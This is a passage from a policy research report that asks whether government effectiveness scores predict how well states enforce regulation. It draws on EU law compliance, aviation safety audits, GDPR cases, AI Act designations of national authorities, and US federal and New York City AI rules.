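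Peer pressure might also work differently. Heart surgeons are judged largely by other heart surgeons, but many of an AI evaluator's peers work for the companies being evaluated. Wanting their respect could push the evaluator to work carefully, or make it harder to publish a result that embarrasses those companies.

National averages therefore still matter, though perhaps more for whether a skilled team can keep its budget and get its decisions obeyed than for whether a state can assemble one. But the states with the most reach over frontier developers are mostly not weak. For them, the more relevant possibility is that a generally well-run state never gives its AI regulator enough engineers, which is the opposite of a pocket of effectiveness.

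## Does government effectiveness predict enforcement of other regulation?

Scores for administrative quality help predict how well states carry out other regulation. EU members with better bureaucracies break fewer EU laws, and countries with higher government effectiveness do better in audits of how they supervise aviation. The scores are most predictive when a state badly wants to comply. They predict poorly which well-run states will act against their own interests or against a large company based on their territory.

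### Compliance with EU law

EU law makes a good test because the same rules bind every member state. Most violations concern directives, which each state has to write into its own law and then apply. If the European Commission thinks a state has failed to do so, it sends a letter of formal notice, followed by a warning called a reasoned opinion. It can then take the state to the European Court of Justice.

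The resulting records mostly measure whether a state obeys EU law rather than whether it makes companies obey. The two overlap, since a government that lets factories ignore an EU pollution limit is itself breaking EU law. But the records also include late or faulty legislation, which is a failure at a step before enforcement. They miss violations the Commission didn't notice or chose not to pursue.

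*Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) uses more than 6,300 violations to test three explanations for why states break EU law. A state may be powerful enough to bear the consequences, it may lack the ability to comply, or it may not accept the rule as legitimate. An earlier version covering 1978 to 1999, *Recalcitrance, Inefficiency, and Support for European Integration* (Börzel, Dudziak and colleagues, 2007), found that power and ability together explained the differences between states best. Powerful states broke EU law most often, and small states with efficient bureaucracies broke it least. Among powerful states, the more efficient United Kingdom and Germany complied much better than France and Italy.

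*Why Noncompliance* (Börzel 2021) extended the test to 2012 by counting the reasoned opinions each state received each year. Voting power is how often a state's vote could turn a losing coalition into a winning one in the Council, where national governments vote on EU laws. Börzel takes bureaucratic quality from the International Country Risk Guide because the World Bank's scores do not go back far enough. The Guide's rating correlates highly with the World Bank's government effectiveness score, and its publisher, the PRS Group, is one of the World Bank's sources.

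The table converts Börzel's coefficients into ratios. A ratio of 0.67 means that a state scoring ten points higher than another on that factor, and the same on the others, received a third fewer reasoned opinions.

| Ten points higher on | 15 older members (95 percent interval) | 25 members (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic quality | 0.67 (0.61 to 0.73) | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.81) |
| Voting power | 2.05 (1.78 to 2.36) | 1.75 (1.55 to 1.97) |
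| GDP per capita | 0.96 (0.91 to 1.01) | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.05) |

A ten-point difference means something different on each scale, so comparing the rows does not show which factor matters most. Börzel considers power and bureaucratic quality about equally important. The intervals are probably too narrow. The 440 observations in the first column come from only 15 countries, whose voting power and bureaucracies change slowly, so they provide much less evidence than 440 independent observations would.

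As in the vaccine study, administrative quality predicted performance, but income did not. The estimate for income is also fairly precise here. France and Italy are among the EU's richer members but complied about as badly as Greece and Portugal, which suggests that money does little for compliance unless the administration can organise how it is used.

### Why powerful states comply less

Powerful EU states received more reasoned opinions than weaker ones. They would have received fewer if their power had let them bargain for EU laws that suited them, or had frightened the Commission out of bringing cases. Börzel concludes that power mainly helps governments resist rules they dislike. Fines and withheld subsidies also have less effect on a large economy.

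The way disputes end supports this. Portugal and Denmark tend to give in early. Italy, France and Germany often hold out until the case reaches the Court, and in a few cases powerful states have defied its rulings even after losing twice.

Some of the apparent effect of power could be due to population size. Council votes depended on population, and a populous country has more factories and local authorities that can break a rule, and more people who can complain. Börzel's regression has no separate variable for population. But the United Kingdom complied better than France and Italy, though it was as powerful, and size alone would not explain why a government keeps fighting a case it has lost.

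Germany shows that a capable state can refuse to comply. In 1990 it cast the only vote against a directive giving citizens access to environmental information. Its local and regional authorities feared a flood of requests, and Germany put off writing the directive correctly into national law for almost ten years, though its civil servants could have drafted the law sooner.

Whether power improves implementation depends on what the powerful party wants. In the vaccine study, countries with more influence abroad started vaccinating earlier, since every government wanted vaccines, but more influential EU states violated EU law more often, because they could use their influence to avoid rules they did not want. The same should hold for companies, so a frontier developer that can afford years of litigation may resist a regulator much as Italy has resisted the Commission.

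### Well-run states that comply badly

Ten of the 15 older members had high bureaucratic quality. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom complied about as well as their power and bureaucracies would predict. Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland and Luxembourg complied worse. The rating therefore separated Greece from Denmark much better than Ireland from Finland, as one would expect given that Ireland and Finland had similar scores.

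Börzel attributes most of these exceptions to domestic politics. States where more people opposed EU membership broke fewer EU laws, with about 18 percent fewer reasoned opinions for every ten extra points of opposition. A government with a Eurosceptic public can tell its partners that voters at home would never accept a costly law, and so win a milder one that is easier to obey. The British government, for example, used more than forty meetings to weaken a directive on environmental impact assessments. Germany won no such concessions and did not finish changing its law until 2001, fourteen years after the directive took effect.

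The explanation fits the Nordic countries and the United Kingdom, but not Austria, where the public was nearly as hostile to the EU as the British public and compliance was still poor. Börzel attributes Austria's record to domestic conflicts over EU laws and an unusually large role for parliament. That may be right, but there are so few exceptions, and several need their own explanation, so it is hard to tell whether these explanations are correct or were just fitted to the cases.

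Ireland and Luxembourg lack the power to defy the Commission for long. Research that Börzel cites attributes their poor compliance records partly to neglect. They had competent officials but assigned too few of them to EU law. A score for the general quality of the civil service would not measure this neglect, which differs from both inability and defiance.

### Countries that wanted to join

Willingness is hard to measure, but the countries applying to join the EU around 2000 all had a strong reason to comply, because they could not become members otherwise. Hille and Knill (2006), in *'It's the Bureaucracy, Stupid'*, studied 13 of them from 1999 to 2003 (65 country-years).

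They measured progress by coding the Commission's annual reports on each country. They added one to three points for each passage of praise and subtracted one to three for each passage of criticism, depending on its strength. The reports cover both the adoption of EU rules and their practical application, so the measure captures more of implementation than a count of laws would. One more passage of weak criticism than average was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in a country's chance of joining the EU in 2004.

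The main predictor was a World Bank score for the quality of the bureaucracy. One extra point on this score was associated with 26 more points of progress (95 percent interval 16 to 36), equivalent to almost nine more passages of strong praise in a single year's report. Progress was also greater where more political actors could block policy changes, although such obstacles are often expected to slow reform. Government spending per person had no clear association with progress. GDP per capita had a positive association that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

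The governing parties' attitude to EU membership did not significantly predict progress either. On Hille and Knill's scale from 1 to 20, a ten-point difference in attitude predicted about 10 more points of progress, with an interval from roughly −2 to 22, so willingness may still have a substantial effect. One would also expect this result if the prospect of membership made even reluctant governments cooperate.

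One weakness is that the Commission's officials and the World Bank's raters could share an impression of a country. If both thought Romania disorganised, the two measures would agree even if the impression was wrong. *Implementation of the Acquis Communautaire in EU Candidate Countries* (Jano, 2012) repeated the analysis with a different method, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with good performance. It also took into account how hard the EU had pressed each country. Bureaucratic effectiveness was again systematically related to progress, but political obstacles to change were not. Because this paper replicates the same study, it does little to rule out a shared impression.

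After joining, the Central and Eastern European members did better than their general scores would predict. Bulgaria's and Romania's bureaucracies were rated no better than Greece's, but the two countries received reasoned opinions at rates close to those of Finland and Sweden. In the model of 25 members, which excludes Bulgaria and Romania, older members received about 1.9 times as many reasoned opinions as newer ones with similar characteristics.

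Börzel attributes this to offices the candidates had set up specifically to handle EU law. These offices tracked each commitment, checked drafts and used fast-track procedures that limited parliament's role. The EU paid for some of their outside help. They are a well-documented example of the pockets of effectiveness described earlier.

The new EU members' advantage over the old ones was greatest in writing directives into national law, which a central office can do. It faded in practical application, which involves many local bodies. Some researchers described EU law in the new members as dead letters, adopted promptly and then ignored, but the evidence for this comes mainly from social policy. A comparison of 24 directives in four policy areas found that the gap between law and practice was wider in the new members than in the old ones only in social policy.

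### Aviation safety

Aviation is closer to frontier AI in that specialists have to judge technically complex companies and sometimes stop them from operating. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments do this. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which has results for 159 countries, the average score rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024.

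A country's score is the percentage of applicable audit questions that it answers satisfactorily. The edition in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. They cover eight elements of supervision, which roughly follow the steps from adopting a rule to enforcing it.

| What the auditors examine | 2014 (percent) | 2024 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
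| Authorities and their resources | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and approval | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Countries score highest for having a law and lowest for getting known problems fixed. Over ten years, their scores for fixing problems rose by only 2 points, the smallest improvement, while their scores for qualified staff rose by almost 15. Hiring and training inspectors evidently does not ensure that anyone acts on what they find. Countries are also better at granting licences than at checking afterwards that the holders still deserve them.

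A count of laws can be misleading, as regional averages for aviation show. In 2024, Western and Central Africa scored 82.6 percent for aviation law, close to the 84.5 percent for Europe and the North Atlantic. But it scored only 35.7 percent for resolving safety problems, about half the 70.5 percent for Europe and the North Atlantic.

*Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026) comes closest to testing the hypothesis on specialist supervision. It compared countries' ICAO audit scores with two World Bank scores, government effectiveness and regulatory quality. Countries with higher government effectiveness did better in the audits, and the link was clearer for effectiveness than for regulatory quality. This is consistent with the regulatory quality score's focus on limiting burdens on business.

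This is better evidence for AI supervision than the vaccine studies, but it concerns the overall audit score. If government effectiveness mainly predicted good laws and manuals, it would do little to help forecast enforcement. The regional averages suggest that states differ most at the later steps, so a regression on the score for resolving safety problems would be especially informative. The association could also partly reflect wealth, since rich countries can afford better inspectors.

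The audits examine how a government supervises aviation rather than how safe its flights are. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker studied airline data from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016 and found better safety where rules were stricter and law enforcement was stronger. ICAO reports that fatal accidents have fallen over the long term since its audits began in 1999, but better technology and other safety measures also contributed.

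Specialist supervision can also change much faster than general administration. Among countries audited more than once in the past ten years, 50 results improved, by an average of about 21 points, and 39 worsened, by an average of about 15. Government effectiveness scores change very little over that period. Two countries with the same stable score could therefore have one aviation authority that is improving and one that is getting worse.

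An AI regulator would have fewer advantages than an aviation regulator. Aviation inspectors can work from detailed international standards, and an airline cannot legally fly without a state's approval. Governments do not license many of the frontier AI developers they would have to regulate, and those developers' safety methods are still unsettled. If many governments still struggle to resolve problems in aviation, they will probably find it harder to do so in frontier AI.

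### Data protection and large technology companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers the kind of company that frontier AI rules target. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads most cross-border cases against it. Ireland therefore supervises Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, and Luxembourg supervises Amazon. Ireland and Luxembourg are both among the five well-run states that complied with EU law less than the quality of their bureaucracies would predict.

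A lead authority has to show its draft decision to the other national authorities concerned. If they object and the lead authority does not accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all of them sit, settles the dispute. In a draft decision on WhatsApp, Ireland's Data Protection Commission proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million for telling users too little about what happened to their data. The Board ordered changes, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In a case about Meta sending Europeans' data to the United States, the Irish draft proposed no fine. The Board required one, and in 2023 Meta was fined €1.2 billion.

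A shortage of staff or skill does not explain these increases well, because the Irish authority had already done the investigations. Part of the difference arose because the Board found violations in the WhatsApp case that the Irish draft had not. The rest could reflect caution about fines that courts might overturn as excessive, or reluctance to hurt companies that bring Ireland jobs and tax revenue. The size of a proposed fine does not show which motive applied.

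Other fines suggest that host countries aren't always lenient. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, then the largest GDPR penalty. In 2024 Ireland fined LinkedIn €310 million, and no other authority objected to its draft decision. The general quality of Ireland's civil service can't have changed enough in three years to explain the difference from the WhatsApp draft. A more likely reason is that the Board's earlier decisions had shown what the other authorities expected.

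Procedure probably explains much of the delay. The WhatsApp case took almost three years, while France fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months after receiving the complaints. France could act without a lead authority because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet have the power to take the relevant decisions. The cases differed in difficulty, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much time the shared procedure adds. A lack of investigators could also slow a lead authority that supervises many of the world's largest technology companies.

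The AI Act avoids some of these problems for general-purpose AI models by making the Commission the supervisor. The Commission doesn't depend on any one company for tax revenue, and no single host country can hold up a case. The Commission could still be slow or reluctant to enforce the rules for other reasons.

### Inability and unwillingness

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a regulator is unable or unwilling to enforce a rule, because in both cases it issues no fines and its investigations drag on. A few signs help distinguish the two.

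A state that is unable to enforce a rule tends to struggle with every task that needs the missing skill, whoever would gain or lose, and to improve when it gets money, training or a better-organised office. The candidate countries fit this description. An unwilling state handles other tasks of similar difficulty but stalls when enforcement would hurt a particular interest, and it uses its skill to argue against the rule. Germany's resistance to the environmental information directive fits this pattern. A sudden improvement when someone else gains the power to decide, as in the Irish cases, is also evidence against inability, though the new decision-maker may read the law differently.

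These differences affect what a government effectiveness score can predict. Among the 15 older EU members, the five with weaker bureaucracies (France, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain) all had poor records, while the ten with strong ones split evenly between good and poor. If enforcement follows the same pattern, a low score is a fairly reliable warning, but a high score shows only that a state could enforce a rule if it chose to. The warning can still be wrong, as the specialist offices in Central and Eastern Europe show, so when a country with a low score adopts frontier AI rules, a forecaster should check whether it has built such an office. For a country with a high score, the more useful questions are who would lose from enforcement and whether they can influence the regulator.

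## Have more effective EU states put the AI Act into practice sooner?

More effective EU states have been at most slightly quicker to name the authorities that will enforce the AI Act. Luxembourg, which has the highest government effectiveness score in the EU, had not finished naming its authorities by June 2026, while Hungary and Malta, which have two of the five lowest scores, had. But with only 27 states, this comparison could easily miss a moderate link.

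### One duty and one deadline

The AI Act gave every member state until 2 August 2025 to designate two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on the market and can demand documents and impose fines. A notifying authority approves the organisations that test certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. One body may do both jobs. Each state must also name a single point of contact for the Commission and the other states.

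Designation is a small natural test of whether government effectiveness predicts implementation. All 27 states had the same duty and deadline, and unlike with vaccines, none had to wait for scarce supplies. The latest World Bank scores describe 2024, so a missed deadline in 2025 could not have lowered them.

The test covers only an early step of implementation. It also concerns the wrong supervisors for frontier AI, because the Commission's AI Office, rather than national regulators, supervises general-purpose models. A strong result would show that more effective states set up AI regulators sooner, but not that they could audit a frontier developer.

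*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In September 2025 only seven had appointed a regulator, according to ECO's *Portugal is not alone*. The delays led the European AI Board, on which every member state has a representative, to postpone a meeting by five weeks. By March 2026 the Commission's public list had contact points for eight of the 27 states, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service.

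### The 27 states compared

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, tracks designations in more detail. Its overview of 17 June 2026 classes a state as "clear" if it had designated both kinds of authority. States with "partial clarity" had a pending bill, had made an announcement or had designated only one kind. "Unclear" states had designated neither.

The table sets these statuses beside the World Bank's 2024 scores, as reproduced in *European Public Administration Report* (Prorok, Baumgartner and Calzola, 2026).

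| State | Government effectiveness, 2024 | Rank | Status, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 2.04 | 1 | Partial |
| Denmark | 1.91 | 2 | Clear |
| Finland | 1.82 | 3 | Clear |
| Sweden | 1.77 | 4 | Partial |
| Netherlands | 1.75 | 5 | Partial |
| Ireland | 1.61 | 6 | Clear |
| Germany | 1.55 | 7 | Partial |
| Austria | 1.51 | 8 | Unclear |
| Estonia | 1.30 | 9 | Unclear |
| France | 1.20 | 10.5 | Partial |
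| Lithuania | 1.20 | 10.5 | Clear |
| Belgium | 1.19 | 12 | Unclear |
| Czechia | 1.18 | 13 | Partial |
| Spain | 1.11 | 14 | Partial |
| Slovenia | 1.09 | 15 | Clear |
| Portugal | 0.95 | 16 | Partial |
| Cyprus | 0.87 | 17 | Clear |
| Italy | 0.79 | 18 | Clear |
| Latvia | 0.74 | 19 | Partial |
| Croatia | 0.71 | 20 | Unclear |
| Poland | 0.67 | 21 | Partial |
| Slovakia | 0.66 | 22 | Partial |
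| Malta | 0.62 | 23 | Clear |
| Hungary | 0.50 | 24 | Clear |
| Romania | 0.42 | 25 | Partial |
| Greece | 0.19 | 26 | Unclear |
| Bulgaria | 0.04 | 27 | Unclear |

Neither source compares the two columns. The averages and correlations that follow are original calculations from their figures.

| Status | States | Mean score | Median score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 13.2 |
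| Partial | 12 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 13.1 |
| Unclear | 6 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 17.0 |

States that had finished scored no higher on average than states that had partly finished. The unclear group scored about a third of a point lower than the clear group, but the 95 percent interval for that gap is roughly −0.3 to 1.0.

A rank correlation summarises the whole table in one number. It is 1 if two measures put the states in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. States with the same status share the average of the places they fill. The nine clear states fill places 1 to 9, so each gets a status rank of 5. Each partial state gets 15.5 and each unclear state 24.5. The average rank among 27 states is 14, so the formula is

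ρ = Σ(aᵢ − 14)(bᵢ − 14) / √(Σ(aᵢ − 14)² × Σ(bᵢ − 14)²)

where aᵢ is a state's rank for status and bᵢ its rank for effectiveness. On the top line, the clear states contribute 67.5, the partial states −15.75 and the unclear states 189, for a total of 240.75. The two sums under the square root are 1,417.5 and 1,637.5, which gives

ρ = 240.75 / 1,523.5 ≈ 0.16

The correlation is weak and positive, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.24 to 0.51. Because so many states share a status, even perfect agreement would have given 0.93 instead of 1.

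Bulgaria and Greece account for all of the correlation, since together they contribute 262.5 to the top line, more than the total. Among the other 25 states the correlation is −0.03, and the four remaining unclear states have an average score of 1.18, almost the same as the clear and partial groups. The data therefore fit the idea that a very low score is a warning sign, as it was for compliance with EU law generally, but two countries are not much evidence. Above that level, the score did not help predict which states would finish first.

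The three statuses are also a crude measure of progress. Spain set up a specialised AI supervisory agency in 2023, two years before the deadline, but counts as partial because its notifying authority had only been proposed in a draft law. Romania is in the same group based on a government memorandum from March 2026.

### Where the lists disagree

Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline. It made the federal network regulator the market surveillance authority and contact point (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The government's bill also gave the regulator the notifying role, so Germany has joined the clear states since June.

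The lists disagree about other countries. In spring 2026, the European Commission's list of contact points named Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, though the decisions of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain still awaited final adoption. It had no entry for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, all of which the Future of Life Institute considered clear. It also named a Latvian authority without marking the decision as pending, whereas the Institute had found only a ministry report suggesting one. The eight listed states had an average effectiveness score of 1.18, compared with 1.05 for the other 19, so this list also suggests a weak link.

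The Commission's delay in updating its list explains part of the disagreement. The list marked Slovenia's decision as pending, although the Slovenian law had taken effect in November 2025 and the country's communications agency, AKOS, says in *Single point of contact* that it is already acting under it. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), which introduces a database of 72 regulatory bodies, also found authorities in national law that were not yet on the Commission's pages.

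Cabas Arráiz and the Institute also differ on Austria, Belgium and Estonia. The database lists all three as having chosen a central AI supervisor, but the Institute found that none had formally appointed one. Both could be right, because a government can choose a regulator long before it passes the law that gives the regulator its powers.

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, goes much further and concludes that every state complied. It counts the bodies that already police product safety, including Greece's recycling agency, because AI may be built into the products they inspect. That count leaves no differences between states to explain. The Institute's stricter classification is more useful here, because giving a recycling agency AI duties on paper is poor evidence that a government has prepared to enforce the AI Act.

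The next table shows how much the correlation depends on these choices.

| Version | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Statuses of 17 June 2026 | 0.16 |
| Same statuses, with effectiveness scores from 2020 | 0.19 |
| Germany counted as clear | 0.20 |
| Germany clear, Denmark partial | 0.12 |
| Germany clear; Austria, Belgium and Estonia partial | 0.30 |

All the correlations are positive, but none reaches the 0.38 or so needed for statistical significance with 27 states. Moving only three countries up a category raises the correlation from 0.20 to 0.30, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

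### How strong a link could 27 states reveal?

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a relationship that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For a correlation, the weakest relationship that n cases can detect this reliably is approximately

r = tanh(2.80 / √(n − 3))

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5 percent risk, and 0.84, from the 80 percent power. Tanh converts the result back to the scale of a correlation. With 27 states, 2.80/√24 is 0.57, and r is about 0.52. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations with many ties.

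A correlation of 0.52 between a general score and performance on one administrative deadline would be strong. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 27 states would have about a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant result. To detect a correlation of 0.16 reliably, researchers would need about 300 states.

Government effectiveness also varies less among EU members than worldwide, which lowers the expected correlation. The standard deviation of their scores is 0.54, about half the worldwide figure. Among high-income countries, the rough estimate of the correlation between effectiveness and vaccine coverage was 0.48. A test on 27 countries would miss a correlation of that size about a quarter of the time.

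The weak result is evidence against a very strong link between effectiveness and early designation, since the interval ends at about 0.51. But we can't tell from it whether there is no link or a modest one, which would still be of some use to a forecaster.

Frontier AI rules would be much harder to study in this way. If six jurisdictions had comparable rules and a researcher could measure how well each enforced them, 2.80/√3 would be 1.62, and the weakest reliably detectable correlation would be about 0.92. The jurisdictions' enforcement would have to match their effectiveness almost perfectly. Any substantial influence from market size or domestic politics would probably hide the link.

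### Denmark's missing supervisors

Denmark has the second-highest government effectiveness score in the EU, and at first it acted on time, as that score would predict. Its law designating authorities took effect on 2 August 2025, the day of the deadline. The law made the Agency for Digital Government both the notifying authority and the coordinating market surveillance authority, and gave supervisory roles to the data protection authority and the court administration.

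A year later, the AI Act's transparency rules came into force. Companies must now tell users when they are talking to an AI and must label deepfakes, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Denmark had nobody to supervise these rules. Its 2025 law evidently did not cover them, and the previous government's second bill, which would have set up the supervision, lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026.

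B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that the digital ministry had told the Danish news agency Ritzau it was still working on the appointments and expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, pointed out that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. An industry association objected that companies could not put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and needed an authority that could advise them.

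Danish officials had met the first deadline and had a bill ready for the second set of rules, but an election stopped the bill. The officials had not become less able, and no one could have predicted this disruption from a government effectiveness score.

The case also shows that a single designation date can mislead, because the AI Act takes effect in stages and a state may need new legislation for each one. In June 2026 Denmark counted as clear because it had designated both kinds of authority, but within weeks rules would take effect that no Danish authority could apply. Forecasters should therefore assess a state's readiness for a particular duty, such as labelling deepfakes, rather than for the Act as a whole.

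### Elections and legislation

Elections may have delayed Germany too. Bundesnetzagentur's undated page *Single point of contact* sets out the tasks the regulator expected to have "unless decided otherwise by the new federal government" or the legislature. The regulator was preparing for these tasks before any law had assigned them. The cabinet adopted the bill on 10 February 2026, six months after the deadline, and the law took effect less than six months later. Much of the delay therefore came before parliament received the bill. A change of government could explain this, but so could disagreements between ministries.

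If election dates have nothing to do with how well a state is run, they only add noise to the comparison. That noise would make a real link between effectiveness and designation harder to see, but it wouldn't create a false one.

The type of legal act a state needs probably matters as well. Ireland designated 15 existing bodies through a statutory instrument, which a minister can make without a new act of parliament, and Hungary used a government decree. At least eight of the twelve partial states had draft laws not yet in force. Luxembourg introduced its bill in December 2024, well before the deadline, but the bill had still not become law eighteen months later. The government effectiveness score mostly measures administration and public services, so there is little reason to expect it to predict how fast a parliament passes a bill.

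### Federalism and the number of authorities

Prorok and colleagues identify Austria, Belgium, Germany and Spain as the EU's four federal states. None was clear in June 2026, although their average effectiveness score, 1.34, was above the EU average of 1.09. In a federal state, the national government may have to agree with regional governments on who supervises what and who pays. A document from the Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament, records a dispute over these questions. The German states wanted the law to keep their costs down and to give bodies named under state law priority in supervising AI test environments run by state authorities.

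Without the four federal states, the rank correlation rises from 0.16 to 0.27, as we would expect if federalism had held back some otherwise capable governments, but it is still far from significant. All four federal states fall outside the clear group, but there would be about a 17 percent chance of this if federalism made no difference, so it could easily be a coincidence. Austria, Belgium and Germany were also among the well-run states that broke EU law more often than expected given the quality of their bureaucracies. Whatever caused those earlier failures, whether federalism or something else, may have slowed them again.

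States that give the whole job to one regulator do not appear to have finished sooner, even though they have fewer ministries and agencies to satisfy. Cabas Arráiz lists eight EU states with a centralised model, and only Malta was clear in June. Of the 18 members in the database that spread the work among several bodies, eight were clear. Ireland finished despite having 15 authorities, perhaps because adding a duty to an existing regulator is easier than creating a new one.

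The classification is too uncertain to show that dispersed models are faster. Cabas Arráiz's eight centralised states do not include Cyprus, which the Future of Life Institute gives as its example of a centralised state because the communications commissioner has every role. They do include the Netherlands, although the Dutch draft law of April 2026 divides the work among ten authorities.

### Did states expect the rules to slip?

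A government has less reason to hurry if it expects the EU to postpone the rules. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and the EU adopted them in May 2026. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European standards bodies also missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards that companies were supposed to follow, and published the first one only in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

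The proposal came three months after the designation deadline, so it cannot explain why most states missed that deadline, unless they had guessed that a delay was coming. It better explains slow progress afterwards. Late states also helped cause the postponement, since the EU amended the Act partly because of difficulties in setting up national supervision. The postponement then reduced the consequences of being late.

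All 27 governments could expect the same postponement, so it better explains why states were late in general than why Lithuania finished before Sweden. It might still have weakened the link between effectiveness and early implementation if well-run governments decided their officials had more urgent work. It does not excuse the Danish gap, because the EU did not postpone the labelling duties for new systems.

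### Staff and money

The AI Act requires national authorities to be independent and to have enough money, skilled staff and equipment. A "clear" status is not evidence of any of these. Hungary's market surveillance authority is a government minister, and Finland and Ireland gave AI duties to agencies that already had other work.

Better data may exist. The European Commission has written to remind governments that the Act requires them to report their authorities' financial and human resources. A researcher with those reports could compare government effectiveness with the number of AI specialists each authority employs, which is a much more direct measure of the ability to enforce the Act than the date on which a government named the authority. Ireland's report, for instance, would have to show how many of its 15 authorities employ anyone who can test an AI system.

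## Why do capable governments fail to carry out some of their own AI rules?

Capable governments fail to carry out some of their AI rules mainly because legislators design them badly, agencies lack money or staff, officials don't understand the technology, or the politicians in charge don't want the rules enforced. A government effectiveness score can partly reflect a lack of resources, but it is little help in identifying the other three problems. The United States illustrates this because its federal agencies, states and cities share one national score but have very different enforcement records.

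### Federal agencies' AI requirements

In 2019 and 2020, President Trump issued two executive orders and Congress passed a law to promote AI and govern federal agencies' own use of it. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) split these three measures into 45 requirements, such as publishing a particular report within 90 days. In October and November 2022, they searched public documents for evidence that agencies had met each one. When a requirement was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

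The table shows the results as counts, which follow from the paper's percentages.

| Measure | Implemented | Could not be confirmed | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order (2019) | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI Order (2020) | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 26 | 7 |

Lawrence and colleagues could therefore confirm only 27 percent of the 45 requirements. (They give the count as 11, but 27 percent of 45 is 12.) This is a minimum, because an agency may have acted without publishing anything. If agencies had met every unconfirmed requirement, the share would be 84 percent.

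Missed deadlines are firmer evidence. Agencies missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act, including the one for creating a federal job category for AI specialists. The White House budget office issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months late.

That guidance told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans describing their authority over AI. Lawrence and colleagues identified 41 agencies that probably had to do so, and found plans from five of them. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI and four regulatory actions it intended to take.

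Agencies also had to publish lists of their own uses of AI. A missing list might only mean that an agency used no AI, so Lawrence and colleagues looked separately at 49 agencies and sub-agencies that an earlier study had found using it. Of these, 23 had published no list. The Department of Homeland Security published one but left out the facial recognition system that its border agency describes on a public website.

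Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by orders that did not make clear which agencies had to comply or what counted as AI. When the researchers asked which agencies had to publish plans, they got no answer. The researchers also acknowledge that agencies may have seen little reason to hurry over an order from a president who was about to leave office.

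These requirements applied to the government itself, so no company was obstructing them. Agencies that fail to meet such requirements may well struggle to supervise OpenAI, but meeting them would show only that officials can follow instructions from above.

The federal record has improved a lot since then. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, which reviewed 266 agencies using data up to October 2024, found that 86 percent of the large agencies it singled out had published plans under President Biden's newer rules, compared with 12 percent under the 2019 order. The two groups of agencies differ, so the figures somewhat exaggerate the change. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, checked management and staffing requirements in Biden's 2023 order that were due by March 2024 and found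 that agencies had met all of them, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *GAO*.

Pressure from the White House probably explains this progress better than any general improvement in the civil service does. The newer rules required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer who could be held responsible. Eight agencies had also published a list or an explanation soon after Lawrence and colleagues released their first findings, and the White House budget office has extra authority over the finances of seven of them.

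Officials who award grants seem to have had less help. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a count that found explicit AI guardrails in only 9 of 407 AI-related federal funding notices. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) notes that a 2022 law on AI training for federal employees does not explicitly cover grant specialists.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has a rule much closer to an audit requirement for frontier developers. Under Local Law 144, employers that use software to screen applicants for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test it each year for racial and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

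The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which is the software's selection rate for one group divided by its highest selection rate for any group. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. In US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using software that scores 0.7 as long as it publishes the result.

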